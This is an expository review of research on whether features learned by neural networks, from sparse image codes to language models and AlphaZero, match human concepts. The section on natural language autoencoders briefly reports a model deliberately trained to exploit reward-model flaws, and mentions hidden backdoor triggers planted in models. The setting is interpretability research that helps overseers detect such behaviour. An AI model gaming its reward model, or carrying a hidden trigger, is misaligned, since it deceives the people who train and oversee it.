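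Values at two extremes have short tails, whereas sparse data have long ones, so the two properties are different. Lufkin and colleagues also derived, and confirmed in simulations, that one class of long-tailed signals produces no local filters. However, their signals are much simpler than photographs, and they set out to explain why filters are local, not why filters respond most to particular angles.

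Brito and Gerstner also varied the data, and the features again changed with it. When trained on speech, their rule learned receptive fields limited to a narrow range of frequencies and times. When trained on images from two misaligned eyes, it learned receptive fields that respond to only one eye, like those in animals raised with a squint.

### Does the cortex maximise sparseness?

If the data and an ordinary firing threshold are enough to produce the match, the brain doesn't need to make its activity as sparse as possible. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) tested whether the brain does this. Earlier recordings had found high sparseness, but without a reference value, nobody could tell whether it was higher than selective cells would produce anyway, so Berkes and colleagues looked at changes in sparseness.

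Their first prediction was that sparseness should rise as an animal learns from visual experience, as it did in a sparse coding model they trained on natural images. They recorded from the primary visual cortex of 15 ferrets, aged from about 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, while the animals watched scenes from a film. Sparseness instead fell with age, with a rank correlation of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for the share of recording sites that were inactive.

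The other prediction was that anaesthesia should make activity in the cortex less sparse. In an overcomplete code, several combinations of features can explain the same image. If an input of 2 could come from $x_1 + 1.3\,x_2$, then (2, 0) and (0, 1.54) both fit, as do many mixtures of the two. A sparse coding network uses the connections between its units to settle on one of the sparse answers. When Berkes and colleagues weakened those connections in their model, its activity became less sparse. Isoflurane anaesthesia disrupts such connections in the cortex while leaving the visual input mostly intact, so it should have the same effect. Instead, in three rats watching a film of a walk in the woods, it increased sparseness on all three measures. Berkes and colleagues concluded that high sparseness in the cortex is probably a side effect of selective neurons, or an overestimate from anaesthetised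 animals.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, answered the ferret result. They simulated SAILnet, a network in which each model neuron adjusts its threshold to maintain a target average firing rate. When the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, its activity was sparser than the target required, and sparseness fell as it learned. When it started with low thresholds and weak inhibition, sparseness rose. Both versions ended up about equally sparse, with filters that matched those of macaque monkeys equally well. In Olshausen and Field's program, sparseness also rose or fell depending on the starting point. It rose when the random basis functions started large and fell when they started small.

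The direction of change during development is therefore weak evidence of what the cortex is optimising. But in making this defence, Zylberberg and DeWeese also accept that a network can learn realistic filters without becoming steadily sparser, which is almost all the data view requires.

Berkes and colleagues did not explain the anaesthesia result, and acknowledged that it may be a further problem for sparse coding. A general drop in firing under anaesthesia could raise some sparseness scores by itself, but the measure based on inactive sites also rose, and they chose it partly because it is insensitive to such shifts. Still, the evidence comes from three rats and rests on the assumption that isoflurane mainly disrupts the connections that would make the code sparse.

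### What the shapes of receptive fields can settle

Many learning rules produce oriented edges, so finding oriented edges cannot tell us which rule the brain uses, but comparing their shapes more closely might. The neuroscientist Dario Ringach made this comparison for macaques. According to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* (Hunter and Hibbard, 2016), ICA filters respond to a narrower range of angles and scales than real simple cells do. Real cells also vary more in shape. Many have round, blob-like fields, which the early papers on sparse coding and ICA did not predict.

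Rehn and Sommer removed much of this mismatch with an algorithm that limits the number of active units, whereas Olshausen and Field had penalised the total amount of activity. But learning in their algorithm required each connection to use information about distant neurons, which real synapses are unlikely to have. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) introduced SAILnet to solve this problem. Its neurons send discrete spikes, and each connection changes according to its current strength and the activity of the two cells it joins. A version with 1,536 neurons learned small blobs, striped patches and long edges, covering the range of shapes in the macaque recordings. It used an average of about 75 spikes to represent a patch of 256 pixels.

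SAILnet's stricter form of enforced sparsity could explain its more realistic filters, but so could the size of its dictionary, since it had six times as many neurons as pixels. Zylberberg and colleagues note that Olshausen's approach, which penalises total activity, can produce a similar variety of shapes when the dictionary is at least four times overcomplete. Brito and Gerstner likewise found that the size of the network and the preparation of the images changed the filters more than the choice of learning curve did.

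The assumptions built into a model of images also matter. Standard sparse coding adds parts together, but objects in a scene hide one another. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, compared two sparse models that differed only in how they combined parts. One added the parts at each pixel, while the other used only the strongest part there, which roughly approximates one object covering another. They trained both on the same image patches and learned each model's level of sparsity during training.

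The occlusion model learned a much higher proportion of round fields. Bornschein and colleagues explain that two crossing striped patterns can add up to something like a blob, so blobs are hardly necessary in an additive model's dictionary. If the stronger part covers the weaker one instead, no combination of stripes makes a blob, so the dictionary has to include blobs separately. The occlusion model also used fewer parts, typically four or five per patch compared with seven or eight, and these usually lined up with edges and corners in the image.

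The difference in round fields remained when Bornschein and colleagues fixed both models at the same sparsity. Sparsity alone therefore does not determine the dictionary, which counts against the idea that any sparse learner will recover the same causes. The result also counts against a simple version of the data view, because both models learned from the same data. The models differed in their assumption about how causes combine to make an image. Recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice all show many more round fields than the additive models predict, although somewhat fewer than the occlusion model predicts.

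Some mismatches go beyond shape. Hunter and Hibbard reviewed ICA models trained on pairs of images, one for each eye, and noted that the filters prefer particular offsets between the two views, a bias that researchers have not found in the visual cortex of mammals. The match in early vision is real but less close than the standard pictures of matching filters suggest, and many models achieve it about equally well.

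### Agreement among large models

The data view also needs evidence from models that represent objects and meanings, because filters are not concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training task and type of data. Under this hypothesis, photographs and text are projections of the same underlying events, and a model that captures either well enough captures the events. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things.

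Their explanation doesn't depend on sparsity. One reason they give for convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more data and more tasks leaves fewer options. Another is that larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best solution if one exists. This resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but here competence produces the convergence, and a dense model should converge as well as a sparse one.

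Huh and colleagues tested for agreement by comparing which items each model places close together. In a set of captioned pictures from Wikipedia, each picture has ten nearest neighbours among the other pictures in a vision model, and its caption has ten nearest neighbours among the other captions in a language model. If three of the ten pictures match three of the ten captions, the overlap is 0.3. With 1,024 picture-caption pairs, chance would give an overlap of about 0.01.

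Among 78 vision models, those that solved more test tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models.

Huh and colleagues also cite a study in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first part of one image network to the last part of another through a simple learned layer. Joining a network trained to recognise objects with one trained to recognise places gave good performance. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones, which fits the idea that different networks are more likely to learn the same edges than the same categories.

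#### How much of the agreement is real

Some similarity scores rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes. The first is width. When representations have many dimensions relative to the number of test items, some scores are well above zero even for pure noise. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by chance.

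Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, repeat the whole comparison many times, and treat a score near the top of the shuffled results, $\tau$, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global score that compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall layout or exact distances, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

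In a later paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways, since CKA is global and uses distances while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. They built a global measure that ignores distances, using the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Agreement on these links also grew with model ability, but it weakened as they required the lengths of the links to match.

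Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that this measure is less global than it looks, because the network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those the models shared. They also argued that the global trend could have disappeared because Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best score over all layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still tended to score higher. Global convergence is therefore an open question, but agreement about neighbours has survived each of these tests.

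Even that agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compares vision and language models on collections of up to 15 million items. In the larger collections, each model's closest match for a picture or caption is often a better one, but the two models' matches are no longer the same item. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop in agreement to the measure, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much more alike in a huge collection than in a small one. For example, two models might both group dogs with dogs but differ on which of a thousand spaniels is most similar to a given spaniel.

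These scores are also limited as a test of whether concepts match, because they compare distances between items rather than individual features. Rotating a model's activity space keeps every distance the same but changes the axes. Two models could therefore have perfect neighbour overlap even if a feature in one has no single counterpart in the other.

#### Whether training data explains it

If shared data produces the agreement, models trained on the same data should agree most. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports an example of this in CLIP models, which learn from pictures and their captions. A single rotation can translate between the representations of two CLIP models with different designs, and it works considerably better when both models were trained on the same data.

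A broader comparison is less favourable. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 22,248 pictures of objects through 162 vision models and broke down each model's pattern of similarities into 50 dimensions. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. The most widely shared dimensions tended to group pictures by meaning, such as animals or food. Human raters found no clear theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but only 4% of the most shared.

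Mahner and colleagues then compared models that differed in only one respect at a time. Differences in design, training task or training data did not explain which models had more of the shared dimensions. This is a problem for the claim that models agree because they saw the same pictures. It is less of a problem for the claim that they saw the same *kind* of pictures, since all the training sets consisted of images that people had made or collected. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum, so training of some kind mattered. The result does not support the case for enforced sparsity either, because these were ordinary vision models.

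Dimensions unique to one model contributed about as much to its pattern of similarities as the shared dimensions did. A model can have many recognisable concepts and still do much of its sorting in a way no other model does.

### The argument from human text

Language models raise a problem that Olshausen and Field's landscapes did not, because people wrote the text that the models learn from. Whenever the word "dog" appears in it, someone has already decided that something counts as a dog. A model that learns to predict the text has to keep track of those decisions, so it could copy the human concept of a dog from us even if nothing in the structure of the world favoured that concept.

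This view weakens some of the most striking evidence for shared structure. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the bridge in several languages, but the people writing in those languages all had the concept of the bridge already. Some concepts may differ between languages, but all natural languages come from human minds.

Training on pictures instead of text only partly removes human influence from the data. People decide where to point a camera, and they tend to put nameable things in the middle of the frame. Many image models also train on human labels or captions. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which learn from captions, match language models more closely than other vision models do, and that the match weakens when CLIP is trained further to sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Language in the training data therefore seems to increase the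 match. It cannot be the only cause, because vision models trained without captions also match language models to some degree.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) uses this kind of comparison as evidence that shared training data does not fully explain the match, since text and images have very little direct overlap. But it acknowledges that today's large models cannot be completely independent, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open question.

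The data view has two versions, which differ on what to expect from systems that learn from something other than human records. In the first, the regularities of the world produce the match, so a system that learned only from an unattended camera in a forest should still form something like our concepts of trees and animals. In the second, human choices produce the match, so that system's concepts could be quite different from ours. For photographs of scenery, the first version differs from the shared-structure view only in denying that sparsity is needed. In the second version, the match is inherited from people and may not extend to subjects they have written little about.

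### What should happen if data and sparsity vary separately

If this view is right, changing the amount of enforced sparsity should have little effect on how well a model's concepts match ours, as long as the data stays the same. A dense language model and a sparse one that are trained on the same text, and predict it equally well, should have about the same concepts. Changing the data should change the concepts, even if the amount of sparsity stays the same. For example, removing most of what people wrote about family relationships should damage a model's concept of a cousin, however sparse its activity is.

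Results from early vision mostly fit these predictions. Brito and Gerstner's model learned nearly the same edges when they changed the curve in its learning rule, but it learned other features when they changed the input. Olshausen and Field's method learned stripes from artificial images of stripes. The shapes of the filters fit the predictions less well, because they also depend on the size of the dictionary and on how the model assumes parts combine.

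In language models, a fitted dictionary could create a match that the models lack. The test should therefore start with a measure that needs no dictionary, such as whether, for a set of words, the nearest neighbours in the models are the ones a group of people choose.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their dictionary lost its advantage for editing a model's behaviour when they removed the sparsity penalty. This is consistent with the data view if sparsity helps researchers find features that training on the data put there. The view would not hold if the match with human concepts kept improving as designers made the model itself sparser, while the training text and the model's ability stayed the same.

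## The view that sparse features can stay foreign to people

The shared-structure view and the data view both try to explain why machine features match human concepts. Other researchers doubt that the match is extensive. They suspect that models sort the world partly in ways people do not, and that readable features get most of the attention because people recognise them.

A feature can be foreign in at least three ways. Suppose one fires on pictures of tigers and pictures of cars, an example from Zhang and colleagues. It could be an *artefact*, if the fitting procedure merged two things that the model represents separately. It could be a *learnable concept*, a property common to tigers and cars that people have never picked out but would recognise after enough examples. Or it could be an *ungraspable distinction*, which the model uses reliably but no person could come to understand.

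We cannot tell from the description "tigers and cars" which of these it is. Since Zhang and colleagues count any set of inputs as a concept, a feature that looks mixed is mixed only relative to the human vocabulary. If the feature also appears in other dictionaries, and changing it changes the model's output consistently, it is probably not an artefact. If people learn to apply it, it is not ungraspable. But no experiment can directly show that a feature is ungraspable, because people may fail to learn it only because it was taught poorly.

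### Concepts that only one side has

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently. They picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, with some concepts found in only one. They expect even the concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rename it, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from what people call sentiment.

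Hewitt and colleagues take their main example of a machine-only concept from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, and went on to win. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still have not identified.

They also reject the idea that larger models will converge on human concepts by themselves. They think the gap could seem to narrow while machines approach human ability, but should widen as machines surpass it. They add that one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and that people don't yet have a way to reason about why. This view and the claim by Huh and colleagues that more capable models converge could both be true if models agree on concepts that people lack, as in the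 AlphaFold example.

Hewitt and colleagues propose new words as the remedy. A long description might also work, but a word is easier to reuse and combine, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A useful word leaves out most of the detail so that it applies in many situations, but is not as vague as "thing". It also has to name something just beyond what the learner already understands, or the learner will learn nothing from it.

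To try this, Hewitt and colleagues added words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. Each new word enters the model as a list of numbers, and they trained only those numbers. Each training example paired a preferred answer with a rejected one, so the word came to mean whatever made the preferred answers more likely.

One new word stood for variety. Gemma had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 9. Random guessing would find it within ten tries 69% of the time, but Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding it within 100 tries. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied and sharply raised its chances. Another new word led Gemma to fulfill many requests for long answers that it had never fulfilled before.

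Those two words conveyed human concepts to the machine. To go in the other direction, the team had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word on the difference between the best and the worst. Answers that were "extremely good" in this sense averaged 3.8 on Gemma's own scale, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was good in this sense, and refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was not. The experiment shows that a new word can convey a machine's concept to people, in this case Gemma's standard for a good answer. But this concept was hardly new to people, since ordinary English can already express that Gemma scores rich language highly and refusals poorly.

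### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A surprising move is weak evidence of a new concept, because a program may have calculated further ahead. Chess allows a better test, since people have refined its concepts for centuries and a good move is easy to check. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activity, although its training did not reward human-like play. AlphaZero had no records of human games, so they cannot explain this overlap. Of the explanations so far, the structure of the game fits best. But a search for human concepts cannot show what else the network contains.

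Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't already have. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers assumed that a plan either makes some concept more present or keeps it from becoming more present, so they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines from the same tree. For each concept, they searched for a direction in the network's activity that separates the chosen line from the worse ones at every step.

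Many directions can separate the chosen positions from the rejected ones, and Schut and colleagues took the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Sparse autoencoders use the same kind of sparsity penalty. Suppose the chosen position exceeds the rejected one by 3 on one unit and by 1 on another, and the direction has to separate them by 1. The direction (1/3, 0) does so with a sum of 0.33, while (1/4, 1/4) has a sum of 0.5, so the penalty favours the direction that uses a single unit. The researchers wanted each concept to contain nothing irrelevant. Their penalty limits how many units define a concept, whereas a sparse code limits how many concepts are active on one input. The main experiment has no version without the penalty, so it cannot show whether sparsity helped.

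The team searched two layers of the network in which AlphaZero's games varied along more independent directions than grandmasters' games did, with 8,269 against 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other. The board positions themselves varied along almost the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters.

Two filters then cut down the candidates:

- **Can another network learn it?** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students learned more from them than from random positions out of AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
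- **Is it new to people?** The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from the directions found in grandmasters' games and from those found in AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters, so the study cannot be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts are foreign. The rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or patterns that fit a single position, and the filters would also have removed concepts too difficult to teach.

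Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

All four improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. The largest gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

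In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with the bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so a later queen sacrifice works when it would otherwise lose. This makes up for the time the detour seems to waste. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

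Chess players already knew how to provoke a weakness or sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues conjecture that the difference lies in *when* an idea seems relevant, because human players develop strong expectations about which ideas suit which positions. On this account, the concept combines familiar ideas in a foreign way.

The experiment is small, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. The student networks had random positions as a control, but the grandmasters had no control, so they may have improved partly because they were looking for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who look for strange moves all the time, but they cannot rule it out.

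The concepts also remained hard to put into words. The researchers warn that their descriptions may not capture them, and admit that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles they describe for one concept have in common. The grandmasters seem to have learned to use something that nobody could define. People often learn from examples in this way, so a feature without a good verbal label may still be learnable.

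*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess program, a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The paper describes this as a drift toward alien representations, but the concepts might also become harder to detect if the deeper layers stored them in a different form.

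### Numbers, and agreement that leaves people out

Models can converge with one another without converging on the concepts people use. The way language models represent numbers is an example.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and Tegmark, examined three mid-sized language models. All three represent a number by its position on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line that gives its size. The models add two numbers by combining these positions, much as someone might add hours on a clock.

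On the circle with a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72, and 72 degrees is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The other circles and the straight line supply the rest of the answer.

People who add on paper work through columns of digits and carry, but separately trained models came to add using circles without anyone designing them to. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that models also arrange weekdays and months in circles and use them in calculations. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so a dictionary of single directions may break it into pieces.

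The number circles are only mildly foreign. People don't calculate with them, but anyone who can read a clock can follow the method. The periods of 10 and 100 also match the decimal system in which people write numbers, so human text has probably influenced them. In vision models, Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions shared most widely across models were usually the ones people could make sense of. Features that recur across models are therefore often ones that people share, but recurrence does not prove that people use a feature too.

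### The case for distinctions nobody can grasp

People can learn all the concepts discussed so far, but Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a language model may also represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these *xeno-representations*, and the study of them *xeno-interpretability*.

The proposal depends on separating two tasks that researchers usually combine: locating a representation and interpreting it. Locating it means finding it reliably, measuring when it is active and changing the model's behaviour by altering it. Interpreting it means saying what it stands for. For example, a feature might be active on certain mathematical proofs, musical passages and social situations. Strengthening it might change the model's choice of words and its planning, and suppressing it might remove those effects. Researchers could establish all this and still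 not know what the feature represents.

Sperm whale calls show that researchers can find structure in animal communication without fully understanding it. They can measure structure in the calls' rhythm, tempo and ornamentation, but much of what the calls do remains unknown. This doesn't show that the meaning of the calls is beyond human understanding.

Pierucci and colleagues also explain why nobody would have noticed such representations. Most methods start from a human concept and look for it inside the model, so they need labelled examples of, say, refusal or deception. Sparse autoencoders need no labels during training, but researchers usually judge the resulting features by whether they can name them. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, chose features to study in detail because they had simple interpretations. The familiarity of published features is therefore poor evidence that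 models contain only familiar features, though it is not evidence that they contain unfamiliar ones either.

#### More properties than descriptions

A mathematical argument is meant to show how much room there is for unfamiliar properties. Pierucci and colleagues define a property as any set of a model's possible internal states. Each state can be in the set or out of it, so three states give eight properties and $N$ states give $2^N$.

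If there are infinitely many states, as there are when activity can take any value on a continuous scale, their properties cannot all be put in a numbered list. All finite descriptions in English, mathematics or computer code can be put in such a list, starting with the shortest, so some properties have no finite description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. Any property can therefore be described in principle by listing the states that have it, but the list may be too long to be practical. Even ten units that are each on or off have 1,024 states and $2^{1024}$ properties, or about $10^{308}$. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about $10^{295}$ texts of up to 200 characters, so fewer than one property in a trillion could have a description that short.

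The mathematics is right, but we can learn very little about language models from it. A panel of ten light switches has the same surplus of properties, and we would not call it an alien mind. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that no system would use. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and count something as a representation only if it follows some regularity and contributes to what the model computes.

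That condition weakens the argument more than they acknowledge. A real network is finite, so a text that lists its weights and gives a rule for reading them can pick out any distinction the network computes. For a feature in a dictionary, the phrase "states in which feature 4,172 exceeds 0.3" is enough, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves give a phrase of this kind as an example of a description. So nothing that a trained network uses can be indescribable in the strict sense. People may still not understand the thing described, and counting descriptions cannot measure whether they do.

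They rightly call it an empirical question whether trained models use distinctions that lie beyond human concepts. Their examples are hypothetical. One is whatever lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. The model represents both as lists of numbers, so a midpoint exists, as it does between any two lists. It would matter only if the model used it in some consistent way.

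To find real cases of foreign features, Pierucci and colleagues would look for a structure that turns up reliably, changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it, and yet has no stable interpretation. The first two conditions help to exclude artefacts. But the third also fits a concept that people could learn and haven't yet. AlphaZero's concepts had no stable interpretation in human terms, and grandmasters still learned some of them from a few puzzles.

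Features foreign to people might be easier to find in systems with senses unlike ours than in language models, which learn mostly from human text. An electronic nose, for example, records the responses of an array of gas sensors over time, and a network trained on those recordings could learn distinctions that people cannot perceive. But Pierucci and colleagues describe a learned map of odours that preserves the relationships people perceive between smells and also predicts the responses of distantly related animal species. So a network may still learn familiar structure from an unfamiliar kind of input.

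### How much survives translation into words

Another approach is to translate a model's activity into words and measure what the translation loses. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder that writes English where a sparse autoencoder would produce a list of feature activations. One copy of the language model receives the activity at a single point and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. A second copy receives only the explanation and is used to reconstruct the activity. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction.

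The score is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the activity}}$$

Always guessing the average activity scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The team first trained both copies on summaries of text written by another model, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Scores reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. English text can therefore carry well over half of the variation in the activity, which would be surprising if most of that variation were impossible for people to understand.

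To test whether the explanations were a secret code between the two copies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the readable language came from the initial summaries. In some early runs without those summaries, the explanations became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The reconstruction score does not favour readable language, just as a sparse autoencoder's loss does not refer to human concepts.

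The unexplained 20–40% does not measure how much is foreign. Scores were still rising slowly with more training, and some of the loss may be detail that does not fit into 500 tokens. The share explained also counts large variations more heavily than small ones, whatever their importance, so an explanation with a high score could miss a small but crucial signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be impossible to put into words, such as the hidden trigger for a behaviour that someone has planted in a model, but they don't know how common this is.

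Some statements in the explanations are also false. For an input about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text had not mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and removing true statements worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the pattern was noisy.

One of their experiments shows how a sparse dictionary can make a model look more foreign than it is. The team examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They fitted a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder to it using only general text. The sparse features captured individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. That idea sometimes appeared explicitly in the natural language autoencoder's written explanations.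 An overseer with only the dictionary would have seen a collection of odd habits, even though the model represented their common purpose in a form that could be expressed in English.

For each word in a model's vocabulary, Anthropic's Jacobian lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.) Sparse combinations of these patterns make up what Anthropic calls the J-space. When Claude's J-space contains "France", for example, Claude can use it to recall France's capital, currency or continent.

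The patterns in the J-space are smaller in magnitude than other representations, and most of what the model does, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, does not depend on them. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using its J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

Something outside the J-space isn't necessarily foreign to people. Most people can't say how they put a sentence together, yet linguists have concepts for much of what is involved. The lens can only find patterns that correspond to words the model already has, so a concept that has no word would be hard to find with it, whether or not people could learn it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the J-space as at best a useful approximation of the space in which the model does its thinking.

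## Whether a sparse code has one correct answer

A feature may be an artefact of the dictionary, whether it looks foreign or familiar. Defenders of the shared-structure view have to rule this out. For sparsity to lead separate learners to the same parts, the data must allow only one description with few active parts, or nearly one. Mathematicians call this identifiability, meaning that the data determine the hidden parts uniquely, up to their order and sign. Two kinds of relevant theorem are easy to confuse. Compressed sensing theorems concern recovering a sparse code when the dictionary is known. Uniqueness theorems for dictionary learning cover the harder case, in which the learner must also find the dictionary.

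### With a known dictionary

Suppose a dictionary has $m$ entries, each a direction in $n$-dimensional space, and every input is a sum of at most $k$ of them. If $m > n$, ordinary algebra is not enough to determine which entries went into an input. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) describes two conditions under which sparsity makes this possible.

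The spark condition requires that no two different codes with at most $k$ active entries produce the same input. The pentagon of five directions in Elhage and colleagues' toy network shows how this can fail. If only one feature is active at a time, each input lies along one of the five directions and has one code. If two can be active together, and strengths can be negative, any of the ten pairs can produce any point in the plane, so each input has several codes.

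The input also needs enough dimensions:

$$n \ge C\,k\,\log(m/k)$$

Here $C$ is a constant independent of the other three numbers. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) apply this bound to neural networks in *From superposition to sparse codes*. For example, the activity at one point in the small language model Pythia-160M is a list of 768 numbers. With a dictionary of 4,096 entries and 40 active at a time, $k \log(m/k)$ is about 185, so 768 numbers are enough if $C$ is no more than about 4. Doubling the dictionary would add only 28 to the 185.

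Klindt and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume a known dictionary, because nobody has a list of a model's true features. They also point out that an SAE's encoder lacks the step in which overlapping features compete, as they do in Olshausen and Field's program. An SAE can therefore fail to recover a code even when compressed sensing guarantees that it can be recovered. They suggest that this may be one reason why training an SAE twice gives different results.

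### With a dictionary to learn

Hillar and Sommer proved that the spark condition is also enough to fix the dictionary if every input is an exact weighted sum of at most $k$ entries and the data include enough examples of every combination of entries. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with at most $k$ active entries per input must then match the original, apart from the order and scale of its entries.

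The proof is easiest to see with two active entries per input. Inputs made from entries A and B lie in one plane, and inputs made from A and C lie in another. The two planes cross along a single line, which is the direction of A. Another dictionary can also use only two entries per input, so with enough inputs in each plane, some pair of its entries must span that plane. It therefore has the same planes and the same crossing lines.

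This argument works only if A appears with different partners. If A never appeared without B, there would be only one plane and no crossing line, and many other pairs of directions in that plane would fit the data equally well.

The uniqueness guarantee also needs a lot of data. With randomly drawn strengths, $k+1$ inputs for each combination of $k$ features are enough. Eight features taken two at a time form 28 combinations, so 84 inputs are enough. For 4,096 features taken 40 at a time, the same rule gives about $10^{98}$ inputs. Hillar and Sommer mention computer experiments suggesting that far fewer may be enough in practice.

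Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relax several of these conditions. They allow noise and show that, when the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered dictionary grows only in proportion to it. The data also no longer have to include every combination of features. For eight features taken two at a time, eight pairs arranged in a ring are enough, although each pair needs more examples.

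The theorem also allows the learner's dictionary to have more entries than there are true features, but it then guarantees recovery of only some of them. In an example with 100 true features, each appearing in two combinations, a dictionary with 110 entries is certain to contain at least 90 of those features. The theorem still needs some limit on size, to exclude a dictionary with one entry per input.

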